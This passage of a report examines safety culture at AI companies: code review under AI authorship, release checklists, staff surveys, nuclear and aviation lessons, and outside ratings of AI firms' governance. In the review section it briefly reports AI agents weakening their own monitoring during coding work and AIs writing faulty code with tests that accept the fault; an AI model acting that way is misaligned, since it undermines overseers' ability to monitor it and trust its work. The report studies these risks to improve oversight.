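These are champions' opinions of their own work, but other research gives them some support. *DASP* (2022), which catalogues influences on developers' security behaviour, reports that developers learn best by talking to teammates. Weir and colleagues cite a survey of about 50 developers in which the strongest influence on adopting a security tool was seeing peers use it. Team B also produced a champion of its own, a student who turned out to be good at spotting threats. He later gave a talk on security to newcomers and was about to start a cybersecurity traineeship.

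Apparently no one has tested how much time a champion needs. Half a day a week seems a sensible start for a team of ten, provided the manager removes half a day of the champion's other work. The champion also needs the authority to put a fix on the team's schedule and to take a disagreement to the safety lead. Without that authority, she will soon have a long list of problems that nobody has time to fix, as happened to Team A.

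### How developers treat security when AI writes the code

Much of this research assumed that people write the code. When an AI assistant writes it, developers may think about security only when they review the code, or not at all.

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with an AI assistant. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, though they had just discussed it. (Another passage of the paper gives the number as 12.) Only two caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the program accepted any user ID sent with a request without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a kind of attack he had not considered.

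More experienced engineers did not reliably do better. The study is small, and people may take less care over an unpaid research task. One participant said he would not have accepted the same result at work. The engineers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models may produce safer code without being prompted to.

The engineers had developed some useful habits that their employers had not taught them. Besides asking about remaining concerns, they removed an agent's permission to write files, approved its changes one at a time, or gave it a file of rules before starting. A company could add the question about remaining concerns to a shared prompt template and restrict agents' permissions by default, so that safety no longer depends on which engineer is using the agent.

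### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

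The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%. Because the volume of changes also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of about three times that volume.

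Measured quality did not drop sharply. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A security hole can also stay in a program for years before anyone finds it, so these figures are weak evidence about the dangers that concern a safety team most.

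The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the rise in output, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Managers who ask for more code should therefore not assume that careful review will increase with it. He et al. advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

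### What people should still review

Machines should do the checks that need consistency more than judgement, because people do them badly when tired and can't keep up by hand if the volume of changes triples. On every change, automated checks can run the tests, search for passwords left in the code, flag components with known vulnerabilities and compare a model's evaluation scores with those of the previous version.

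A person should still read any change that affects who can see which data, what an agent may do, or how the company monitors it. The profile flaw in Bappy's study was of this kind. The program did what the engineer had asked, and spotting the danger required knowing who should be allowed to edit a profile. OpenAI's agents also weakened their own monitoring while doing routine coding work. People should also check the tests, because an AI can write a faulty program and a test that accepts the fault.

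A second AI model can help with review, but it may miss the same faults as the first. The company can check for missed faults by having people closely read a random sample of the changes that only machines reviewed. If they read n changes and find no serious faults, they can be about 95% confident that the true share of changes with serious faults is below 3/n. That limit is 6% for a sample of 50 and 1% for a sample of 300.

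### A release checklist for one feature

Suppose the company that built the clinic's message-sorting tool adds a feature that drafts replies to patients. A nurse at the clinic edits each draft before sending it. The following list applies the lessons above, but no study has tested it.

| Item | Owner | Evidence required | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft gives dangerous advice | The team's nurse | Her judgement on each of 300 test drafts, with the drafts attached | The release stops, and nobody can waive this |
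| A person has read every change to permissions, patient data and monitoring | An engineer who did not request the code | Written comments on each change | The team leaves the unread change out |
| Drafts are as accurate for patients with limited English | Machine learning engineer | Error rates and the number of messages tested in each group | The feature stays off for those patients |
| Clinic nurses notice bad drafts | Designer | The share of planted errors that nurses caught in a trial | The designer changes the screen and repeats the trial |
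| Staff on duty can switch the feature off | On-call engineer | A timed log of a rehearsal with this version | The launch waits for a successful rehearsal |

The team can fix problems with four of the items itself, but dangerous advice could kill someone, so the nurse's objection to it is decisive. Even if all 300 drafts are harmless, up to 1% of real ones could still be dangerous, which is up to ten a month in a clinic that sends 1,000 replies a month. The list therefore also includes a test of whether nurses notice bad drafts.

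### How the list turns into box-ticking

For the first release, the nurse spends two days reading drafts and finds two that would have told patients to wait when they needed an ambulance. The team fixes the problem and launches a week late. By the fourth release she has found nothing wrong for months, and her manager gives her one afternoon to read the 40 drafts that an AI reviewer rated most doubtful.

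By the eighth release, someone has copied the previous form to save time, including the entry "no dangerous drafts". The engineer approves 30 changes in ten minutes without a comment. The on-call engineer attaches the log of an old rehearsal because the switch has not changed. Each shortcut seems reasonable on its own, and the completion rate has stayed at 100%.

An auditor should therefore give little weight to the completion rate and check the evidence. The nurse can't have read 300 drafts in 12 minutes, and a log dated before the new version existed can't show that the new version's switch works. Identical wording on several forms suggests copying, and ticks dated after the launch show that the checklist didn't influence the decision to launch. The auditor should also ask when an item last failed, because if none has failed in a year of frequent releases, people have probably stopped checking.

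The auditor could find out whether the nurse catches dangerous drafts by slipping five into her 300 and counting how many she reports. Such tests can go wrong, as Team A's saboteur shows, so staff should know that they happen, and the auditor should reveal each planted draft straight after the review and keep the results out of appraisals. If the nurse misses most of them, the company should first find out how much time her manager gave her.

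## Measuring the culture from inside

An auditor who checks a release form learns about one routine in one team. To judge a whole company's culture, leaders need to know what staff believe, what they do under a deadline, and where the two differ. Nuclear operators and their regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and they don't rely on surveys alone.

### A self-assessment on the nuclear model

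The IAEA's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) combines questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* draws on six years of similar work in nuclear organisations. An AI company with 200 staff could use the same methods on a smaller scale.

The company first chooses which aspects of culture to assess. The IAEA's ten traits are a good starting point, since they cover how leaders behave, how staff raise concerns, how people make decisions and whether anyone fixes known problems. A general questionnaire works less well. The FAA's first staff survey, in 2022, sorted the agency's habits into constructive, passive and aggressive styles. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that inferring safety from such categories takes a considerable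 leap, and some staff could not see how the questions related to their work. The FAA switched to questions on the ten traits a year after that first survey.

It also helps to set the standard before measuring anything, because managers who dislike the results will then find it harder to lower the standard. Perry (2016), in *Can a company measure its own Safety Culture*, reports that DNV GL, a risk management company, described what a world-class safety culture would look like there before assessing the culture it had.

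An outside firm should run the survey, so that no manager holds an individual's answers. The FAA's second survey had more than 80 questions, but each person answered a random 20, two for each trait, in less than eight minutes on average. About 37% replied, up from 30% the year before. The NRC's own staff surveys have response rates of 70% or more, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) criticises the number of NRC employees who fear reprisal.

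A survey's invitation can affect who replies. In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) surveyed DNV's staff in two countries about cybersecurity. The response rate was 67% in one country but only 30% in the other, probably because of a local policy against links in emails. Some staff mistook the invitation for a phishing attack, so those who didn't reply may have included some of the most careful people.

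Interviews can help explain survey answers. In interviews by Bach and colleagues, staff knew to take a security concern to their line manager but were often unsure what happened to it afterwards. An interviewer at an AI company could ask each person to describe the last time they doubted a test result, whom they told, and what that person did. The interviews should also include contractors, because Bach and colleagues found that external staff had less access to training and policies.

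Assessors should also sit in on launch meetings and note who raises a doubt, how the chair responds and whether the plan changes. People behave better when watched, so assessors should compare what they see with the minutes of meetings they did not attend.

When NRC inspectors find a fault at a plant, they can label it with the working habit that contributed most, such as poor control of maintenance work. Four or more findings with the same label within 12 months count as a theme. An AI company could label its incident reviews and launch decisions in the same way. It might find that in four separate incidents, each of which had looked like bad luck, on-call staff noticed a warning and failed to pass it on. The *NAS Safety Culture Guidance Document* advises assessors to judge the quality of incident reports before searching them for signs of culture, because a report that stops at "human error"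 will contain few.

The people who handled each source should write down their conclusions before comparing them. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that questionnaire and interview data differed at Norway's rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone are insufficient. Such differences are often the most useful result. If 85% of staff agree that launch reviews are open, but the minutes show that no review has ever changed a date, the company can ask about that discrepancy next.

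The company then takes the results back to staff and asks what they mean. The National Academies committee quotes an earlier report that called survey scores "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change", because their main use is to start these conversations. Acting on the results is harder. Norway's rail administration worked hard on improvements after its first assessment, but Rolfsen found that these had the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct. A company that rarely finishes its safety fixes may not finish its plan to improve the culture, so it should repeat the assessment every year or so. The FAA now runs its survey every year to track trends, according to Beckel and colleagues.

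### How well survey scores predict accidents

Christian and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workplace safety and found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared this result with two other meta-analyses, from 2006 and 2010. Across the three, correlations with accidents and injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, so climate scores account for about 5% to 15% of the variation. Correlations with safe behaviour were higher, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported that behaviour themselves.

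The 2010 analysis by Beus and colleagues also compared studies that surveyed staff before the injuries with studies that surveyed them afterwards. Injuries predicted an organisation's later climate scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. Staff who have seen a colleague hurt will rate their employer lower, so a bad score may reflect a past accident more than the risk of another. The scores also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, which is another reason to repeat the survey.

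Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2019) pooled 120 samples to compare general questionnaires with ones written for a particular industry. The industry-specific questionnaires were more closely related to safe behaviour, but neither kind was clearly better at predicting accidents and injuries. An AI company therefore has some reason to write its own questions, but they may not predict incidents much better than general ones.

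Accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to use for comparing sites, so Morrow and colleagues used other signs of trouble. In summer 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take a safety culture survey and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, which made up 97% of all U.S. nuclear plant sites. They then compared each site's average survey score with its safety record that year and the next. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own safety institute, which gave them unusually good data. A negative correlation in the table means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems.

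| Measure at each site | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Workers' safety allegations to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings linked to working habits | −0.39 | −0.20* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
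| Staff injuries | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

With four further measures included, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, compared with about one expected by chance, so the survey clearly measured something real. But a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only 7% of the variation in shutdowns, and poor management might have caused both a plant's low scores in 2010 and its higher number of shutdowns in 2011. Overall scores had no significant relationship with injuries in either year, so a company can't assume that a good injury record means its main hazard is under control.

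One company rarely has enough teams to test whether its own survey predicts anything. A correlation had to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant across 63 sites, but would have to reach 0.44 across 20 teams, which is higher than nearly every figure in the table. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction but not significant. Several AI companies would need to ask the same questions and pool their results.

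The American study also suggests that questions about what colleagues do may be more useful than questions about what a good employee should believe. Almost all workers agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and average agreement on this topic was 6.54 out of 7, but the answers were unrelated to most measures of performance. Answers about questioning attitude, such as whether people at the plant promptly report dangerous conditions, were among the best predictors. Their correlation with workers' allegations to the NRC was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011.

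A company can test its survey questions on two teams it already knows are different. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish between nuclear plant groups that should have differed. A survey with that problem is unlikely to identify a team in trouble.

### What the Snorre Alpha survey missed

In 2003, researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform off Norway, and got favourable results. On 28 November 2004, the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well there. Gas surrounded the platform and could have ignited at any moment. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. Aspects of the culture that had looked strong in the survey looked weak in the investigations, and he concluded that such surveys have little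 predictive value.

*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) uses the investigation reports to reconstruct what went wrong. Planners changed the order of work on an old, damaged well without thinking through how the changes would affect its barriers against gas. They postponed a meeting about the risks until 19 November, then cancelled it because the drilling rig became available two days early and work started on the day of the meeting. Managers had also suppressed employees' critical remarks about control of the well. Statoil's own inquiry blamed inadequate planning, a poor grasp of the risk and failure to follow the company's rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*.

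The survey and the investigations produced different kinds of evidence. Staff rated general statements on a five-point scale in a year without a disaster. The investigators had plans, dates and witnesses for one decision that had gone wrong, and could ask why nobody held the risk meeting. A survey question about whether managers take risk seriously would not have revealed a cancelled meeting, and this one was cancelled a year after the survey.

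The culture may also have deteriorated after the survey. Statoil took over the platform in 2003, becoming the staff's third employer in four years, and was changing the drilling contractor while it planned the work on the well. The survey also took place on the platform, but a unit on land did much of the planning. The platform's staff may have been right about themselves. About 35 of them stayed aboard and regained control of the well, which Wackers and Coeckelbergh attribute partly to their skill, their trust in one another and regular emergency drills. An AI company could make the same mistake by surveying its engineers about safety and leaving out the executives who set launch dates.

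*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) repeated Antonsen's comparison in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In September 2013, 31 of the squadron's 76 members completed a 28-item survey. For each item, they chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

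The survey had suggested that the squadron was open and its members knew their own limits. But the accident investigators found that the copilot had noticed the post and not mentioned it, because it seemed far enough away. Irritation with a ground marshaller and a group of bystanders had also distracted the crew. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that the copilot may have seen no need to speak, rather than being afraid to.

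The paper's title claims too much, because one accident can't show that high scores predict accidents, and the researchers did not look at squadrons with similar scores and no accident. The survey had also contained a warning. When asked how the squadron used safety reports, 39% of respondents, the largest share, chose the worst of the five descriptions. The investigators then found that a helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier. Following up that survey answer in interviews might have revealed more than the overall results did.

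Hindsight can also mislead investigators. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning (2015)* warns that when Norwegian investigators blamed "poor culture", they may have stopped looking for other causes too early. Neither a survey nor an inquiry gives the true state of a culture, and an inquiry comes too late to correct a survey because it follows an accident. Interviews, observation and records can provide some of the detail found in an inquiry before an accident happens.

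### What missing replies can hide

Suppose the AI company surveys its 200 staff and 120 reply. Of these, 96, or 80%, say they feel safe to object. This doesn't show that 80% of all staff feel safe, because the company doesn't know how the 80 people who didn't reply feel.

The true share is 48% (96 of 200) if none of the 80 people who didn't reply feel safe, 68% (136) if half of them do, and 88% (176) if they all do. In general, if a share r of staff reply, and p of those who reply and q of the others feel safe, the true share is rp + (1 − r)q. The survey measures r and p, but q is a guess. People who fear their manager have an obvious reason not to reply, so assuming that q equals p is usually optimistic.

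The lower the response rate, the wider the range. If 80% of respondents feel safe, the range is 30% to 93% at the FAA's response rate of 37%, and 56% to 86% at a rate of 70%. The margin of error that companies often print beside a survey result does not account for this, because it assumes that the people who replied are a random sample.

The company could narrow the range by having the outside firm telephone 20 randomly chosen people who did not reply. If all 20 answered and ten felt safe, the best estimate for the whole company would be 68%, with a likely range of roughly 60% to 76%. The firm would need to know who had replied, but not what they answered, and to keep the list from the company. All these figures assume honest answers, but staff who doubt that the survey is anonymous may say they feel safe when they don't.

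### One frightened team

A company-wide survey can find that 80% of respondents feel safe to object and still hide a serious problem in one team. Suppose the company has ten teams of 20, and 12 people from each answer the survey. In nine of the teams, 94 of the 108 respondents feel safe to object, or 87%. In the tenth, only two of 12 do, but the company's average is still 80%. If the tenth team tests models for dangerous capabilities, its objections matter most, and most of its respondents don't feel safe raising them.

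Chance would almost never produce such a low result. If 80% of people everywhere felt safe, two or fewer of a team's 12 respondents would feel safe in fewer than one in 100,000 surveys. A result of eight out of 12 calls for more caution, because chance alone would produce one that low about one time in five. If a manager ranks teams by such small differences, the order will mostly reflect chance.

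Results for small teams can also expose individuals. If all five people who replied from one team say they are afraid, their manager knows how each of them answered. Leaving out small teams' results does not always prevent this. If a company reports that 15 of 20 respondents in a two-team department feel safe, and that 15 of 16 in the larger team do, subtraction shows that none of the four respondents in the smaller team feel safe.

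Background questions create the same risk. The IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report for an invented nuclear plant, breaks down respondents by department, workgroup, type of work and supervisory position. In an AI company, a department and a job type might be enough to identify its only biologist. The outside firm could publish results only for groups with at least ten replies, combine similar small teams, and check that nobody can work out a withheld result by subtraction. It still needs to act on the results it can't publish. An interviewer could visit several teams, including the frightened one, so that the visits don't reveal which team had bad results.

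### Surveys of AI company staff

In 2026, AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. The survey asked what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they could use. The core questions took about five minutes and an optional extension took ten more. AIWI designed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised a report but had not posted any results on the survey's page.

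Anonymity made it hard to confirm that respondents worked at these companies. AIWI planned to check this by using what it knew about how it had recruited people, looking for odd patterns in how they completed the survey, and including small questions that only insiders could answer. It told staff that it collected no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it said that it monitored metadata on how people completed the survey. It may have meant two different kinds of data, but staff worried about exposure would need a clearer explanation.

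People who choose to answer a survey from AIWI, a whistleblowing group, may have more concerns than their colleagues. AIWI also can't calculate a response rate if it doesn't know how many people saw the invitation. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. The survey could still show which barriers people describe and which channels they have never heard of.

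*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey published by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and more than half said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

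A reader should find out who the "AI workers" were before repeating a figure like this, because researchers at a frontier company and salespeople at a start-up that uses a chatbot face different risks. The number of people surveyed also matters, but less than how the agency found them. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but no such margin would apply to volunteers who responded to an advertisement, however many there were.

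The headline mentions safety, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who let a colleague exaggerate a product's abilities would count even if nobody was in danger. The figure also doesn't show how often the same people did speak up. Most of the employees in Milliken's 2003 interviews, who did not work in AI, had also kept quiet about a problem, so even if the 82% is accurate, it does not show that AI companies are worse than other employers. An agency that wants press coverage also has a reason to emphasise its most striking number, although that doesn't make the number wrong.

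Even a large survey can't measure a team's safety culture if its questions are about something else. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The questions were about what worries them about the technology, so the results can't show whether they feel able to object at work.

A company can get a more useful answer by asking its own staff about a specific period. It could ask whether they had a concern about a model's safety in the past three months, whether they told someone who could act on it, and what happened next. These questions separate people who had nothing to report from people who stayed silent, which the 82% figure may not do.

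### Behavioural indicators and how people game them

A company also needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Serious accidents are usually too rare to provide it. Lofquist recounts that when Norwegian investigators reviewed civil aviation in 2005, they found so few accidents that they could hardly tell whether safety had changed. Counts of reported incidents can mislead too, since they often rise when reporting improves. The table therefore lists what people do when safety competes with other goals. No study has tested these behaviors as a set in an AI company.

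| Indicator | How people can game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a concern to a written answer | Send a fast reply that answers nothing, or ask staff to raise concerns aloud so that no record exists | Ask a random sample of the people who raised concerns whether the answer addressed their point |
| Share of launches delayed for safety | Relabel an ordinary delay, or announce an early date in order to postpone it | Look for a written safety concern from before the delay |
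| Number of safety objections that leaders overrode | Persuade the objector to withdraw before anyone records the objection | Ask reviewers in private which objections they dropped, and why |
| Share of concerns that staff raise under their own names | Discourage people from using the anonymous line | See whether the total number of concerns has fallen |
| Share of completed fixes that pass a second test | Retest only the easy ones | Have someone outside the team choose fixes at random |

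The way a company calculates an indicator can also make its culture look better than it is. Suppose a company answers four of ten concerns within three days and leaves the other six open for three months. The median response time is at most three days for the answered concerns, but at least three months for all ten. The calculation should include open concerns, because otherwise managers can improve the figure by ignoring the difficult ones.

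Most of these indicators have no ideal value. A company that delays half its launches may be careful, or it may start its safety reviews too late. The launch records can show which is true. A change from one year to the next is often easier to interpret than a single figure.

The NRC also counts the concerns that workers bring directly to it, because a sharp increase can mean they no longer trust their plant's own process. In 2010 the average site had about six such allegations, and one had 66. An AI company's board could ask how many concerns staff brought directly to it and how many of those they had first raised with a manager. But if managers' bonuses depend on the number of direct concerns, managers will have a reason to keep staff from going to the board.

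## Judging a company's culture from outside

Regulators, investors and people with job offers usually can't survey a company's staff or sit in on its launch meetings, so they have to judge its culture from what the company publishes and whatever else becomes public.

### What an outsider can see

Policies and safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to obtain. An outsider can compare their wording with earlier versions and with rivals' promises, but can't tell from the documents whether the company keeps its own promises.

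A company's conduct in a dispute is more informative, particularly if the case reaches a court or tribunal that hears both sides. The outcome matters as much as the accusation. In one British case, a senior sales employee at Google said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. A judge later dismissed all three of her claims, but anyone who had read only the first news stories would have counted the case against Google.

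Departures and incidents are harder to interpret. Several public resignations may mean that a company treats critics badly, or that it leaves former staff unusually free to talk. A company with many known incidents may simply publish more of them.

Outsiders rarely see the minutes of launch meetings, the objections leaders overrode or the results of staff surveys, and they can't see who noticed a problem and kept quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at the AI companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Two of the three are Chinese, and the institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that staff there feel safe speaking up.

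### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores for an overall score.

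| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (an A is 4.0) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
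| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

(One passage of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

The governance domain has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure, including whether anyone other than shareholders can put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing.

The transparency indicator measures whether an outsider can read the company's whistleblowing policy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. The top level also requires a company to publish how many reports it receives and what it does about them.

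For the quality indicator, the institute's staff scored each policy on 29 items, drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. They gave zero wherever they found no information. The leading companies scored well on banning retaliation and covering AI safety concerns. All nine companies scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation, measuring whether the system works, and having an outsider certify it.

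Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its 2026 policy describes an anonymous line that allows replies. Google had not published a whistleblowing policy but scored slightly higher than OpenAI, largely because of its own survey answers.

The last indicator, reporting culture, concerns what companies do. Evidence for it includes past whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disparagement agreements, leaders' public statements, leaks and departures linked to safety. The institute's description of best practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the previous two years.

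The reviewers were given no such survey for any of the nine companies, so they had to rely mostly on disputes that had reached the press. A company that published one would also have to report its response rate for the 70% to mean much.

### Meta's policy and Meta's conduct

Meta's whistleblower policy is available to its staff but not to the public. Using Meta's survey answers and other documents, the institute gave the company full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation and for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. It gave Meta zero on promising that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

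That gap matters because Meta enforces such agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed one when she left and later published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing the agreement and suppressing other dissent. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta to "align culture with policy".

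A Meta engineer who is deciding whether to report a dangerous model will probably know about the fines and may never have read the list of forbidden retaliation. Meta could fairly reply that the book is about her years at Facebook, not AI safety, and that she had signed a contract, but it was free not to enforce that contract. A case like this one shows how a company acts when a critic embarrasses it, which can differ from what its policy says it will do.

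### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only what companies had written. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they rated 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

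Three of the criteria concern culture:

- **Tone from the top** is language that makes clear the company is committed to managing the risks of its models.
- **Risk culture** is a commitment to build such a culture, or parts of one, such as training and safety drills.
- **Speak-up culture** is a clear whistleblowing procedure and a commitment to staff speaking up about breaches.

Each counts for a third of the culture score. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from zero to full marks on all three would raise its total by only 2.5 percentage points, so the total barely reflects culture.

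Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for risk culture. The chip company NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on speaking up, at 90% each. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The scorers took each framework at face value and ignored other documents. OpenAI scored only 25% for speaking up because it doesn't promise in its framework to protect people from retaliation, although it does in its separate policy on raising concerns. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with good practices and few documents, and overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through.

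### Why xAI scored 75% and an F

Five companies appear in both assessments. The first four columns of figures come from the framework study, and the last comes from the Index.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture overall | Governance grade in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | B |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | C |
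| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | D+ |

xAI comes second of the five for culture on paper and last for governance in the Index. Its 75% for speaking up rests on two sentences in its framework. One allows employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The other says they have whistleblower protections if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The scorers wanted more detail but gave credit for the clear statement.

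The 50% for risk culture is harder to justify. It is based on a plan to survey employees about "their views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability. A company could run that survey without learning whether employees were afraid to report a fault.

The Index reviewers had other evidence from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 survey. In it, xAI said it had a non-public whistleblowing policy, which explicitly covered only breaches of law and set no deadlines for investigating reports. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute used the earlier answers and scored xAI's policy at 1.0 out of 10. This may be slightly too harsh, because xAI got zero for protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework, though its framework promises that protection.

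xAI's conduct gives some reason to doubt its written promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. In August 2025 it also replaced several firm commitments in an earlier version of the framework with statements of what it "may" do.

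The results differ mostly because the two assessments measure different things. xAI earned 75% for writing down a promise, and an F because the reviewers saw little sign of an organisation set up to keep it. The difference doesn't show that xAI's culture collapsed between the assessments. SpaceX did buy xAI in February 2026, and xAI's overall grade in the Index fell from a D to an F. But the summer edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and xAI's overall score was only 0.05 below a D−. An outsider can treat a high-scoring framework as a list of promises to check.

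### What the EU and the US standards agency ask for

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the code calls for developers of the most capable models to promote a healthy risk culture, and gives examples of what would indicate one. The right-hand column of the table suggests evidence for each example, but the code does not prescribe this evidence.

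| Sign of a healthy risk culture | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Leaders explain the safety framework to staff | Engineers chosen at random can say when it would stop their own work |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Minutes of a decision that changed after an objection |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines for the people who assess risk |
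| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to | The questions, the response rate and the results for each large team |
| Staff use the reporting channels and the company acts on reports | Numbers of reports, response times and what changed |
| The company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy and makes it easy to find | The policy on its website and dated reminders |
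| The company doesn't retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities | What happened to those workers' jobs over the next two years |

An outsider can check only the published policy without the company's help. The rest would have to come from the company, its staff or an official investigation. Because these are examples, a company could also argue that its culture is healthy without meeting all of them.

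When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provision on culture. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. A fine for poor culture alone seems unlikely because the provision's wording is so general, but investigators looking into an incident could ask for the evidence in the table.

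The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST asks organisations to adopt policies and practices that encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset", to document and communicate the risks of their systems, and to make it possible to test systems, identify incidents and share information. It also asks them to let people from different disciplines and backgrounds inform decisions about risk. Its accompanying guidance suggests protecting whistleblowers and setting up ways to challenge design decisions.

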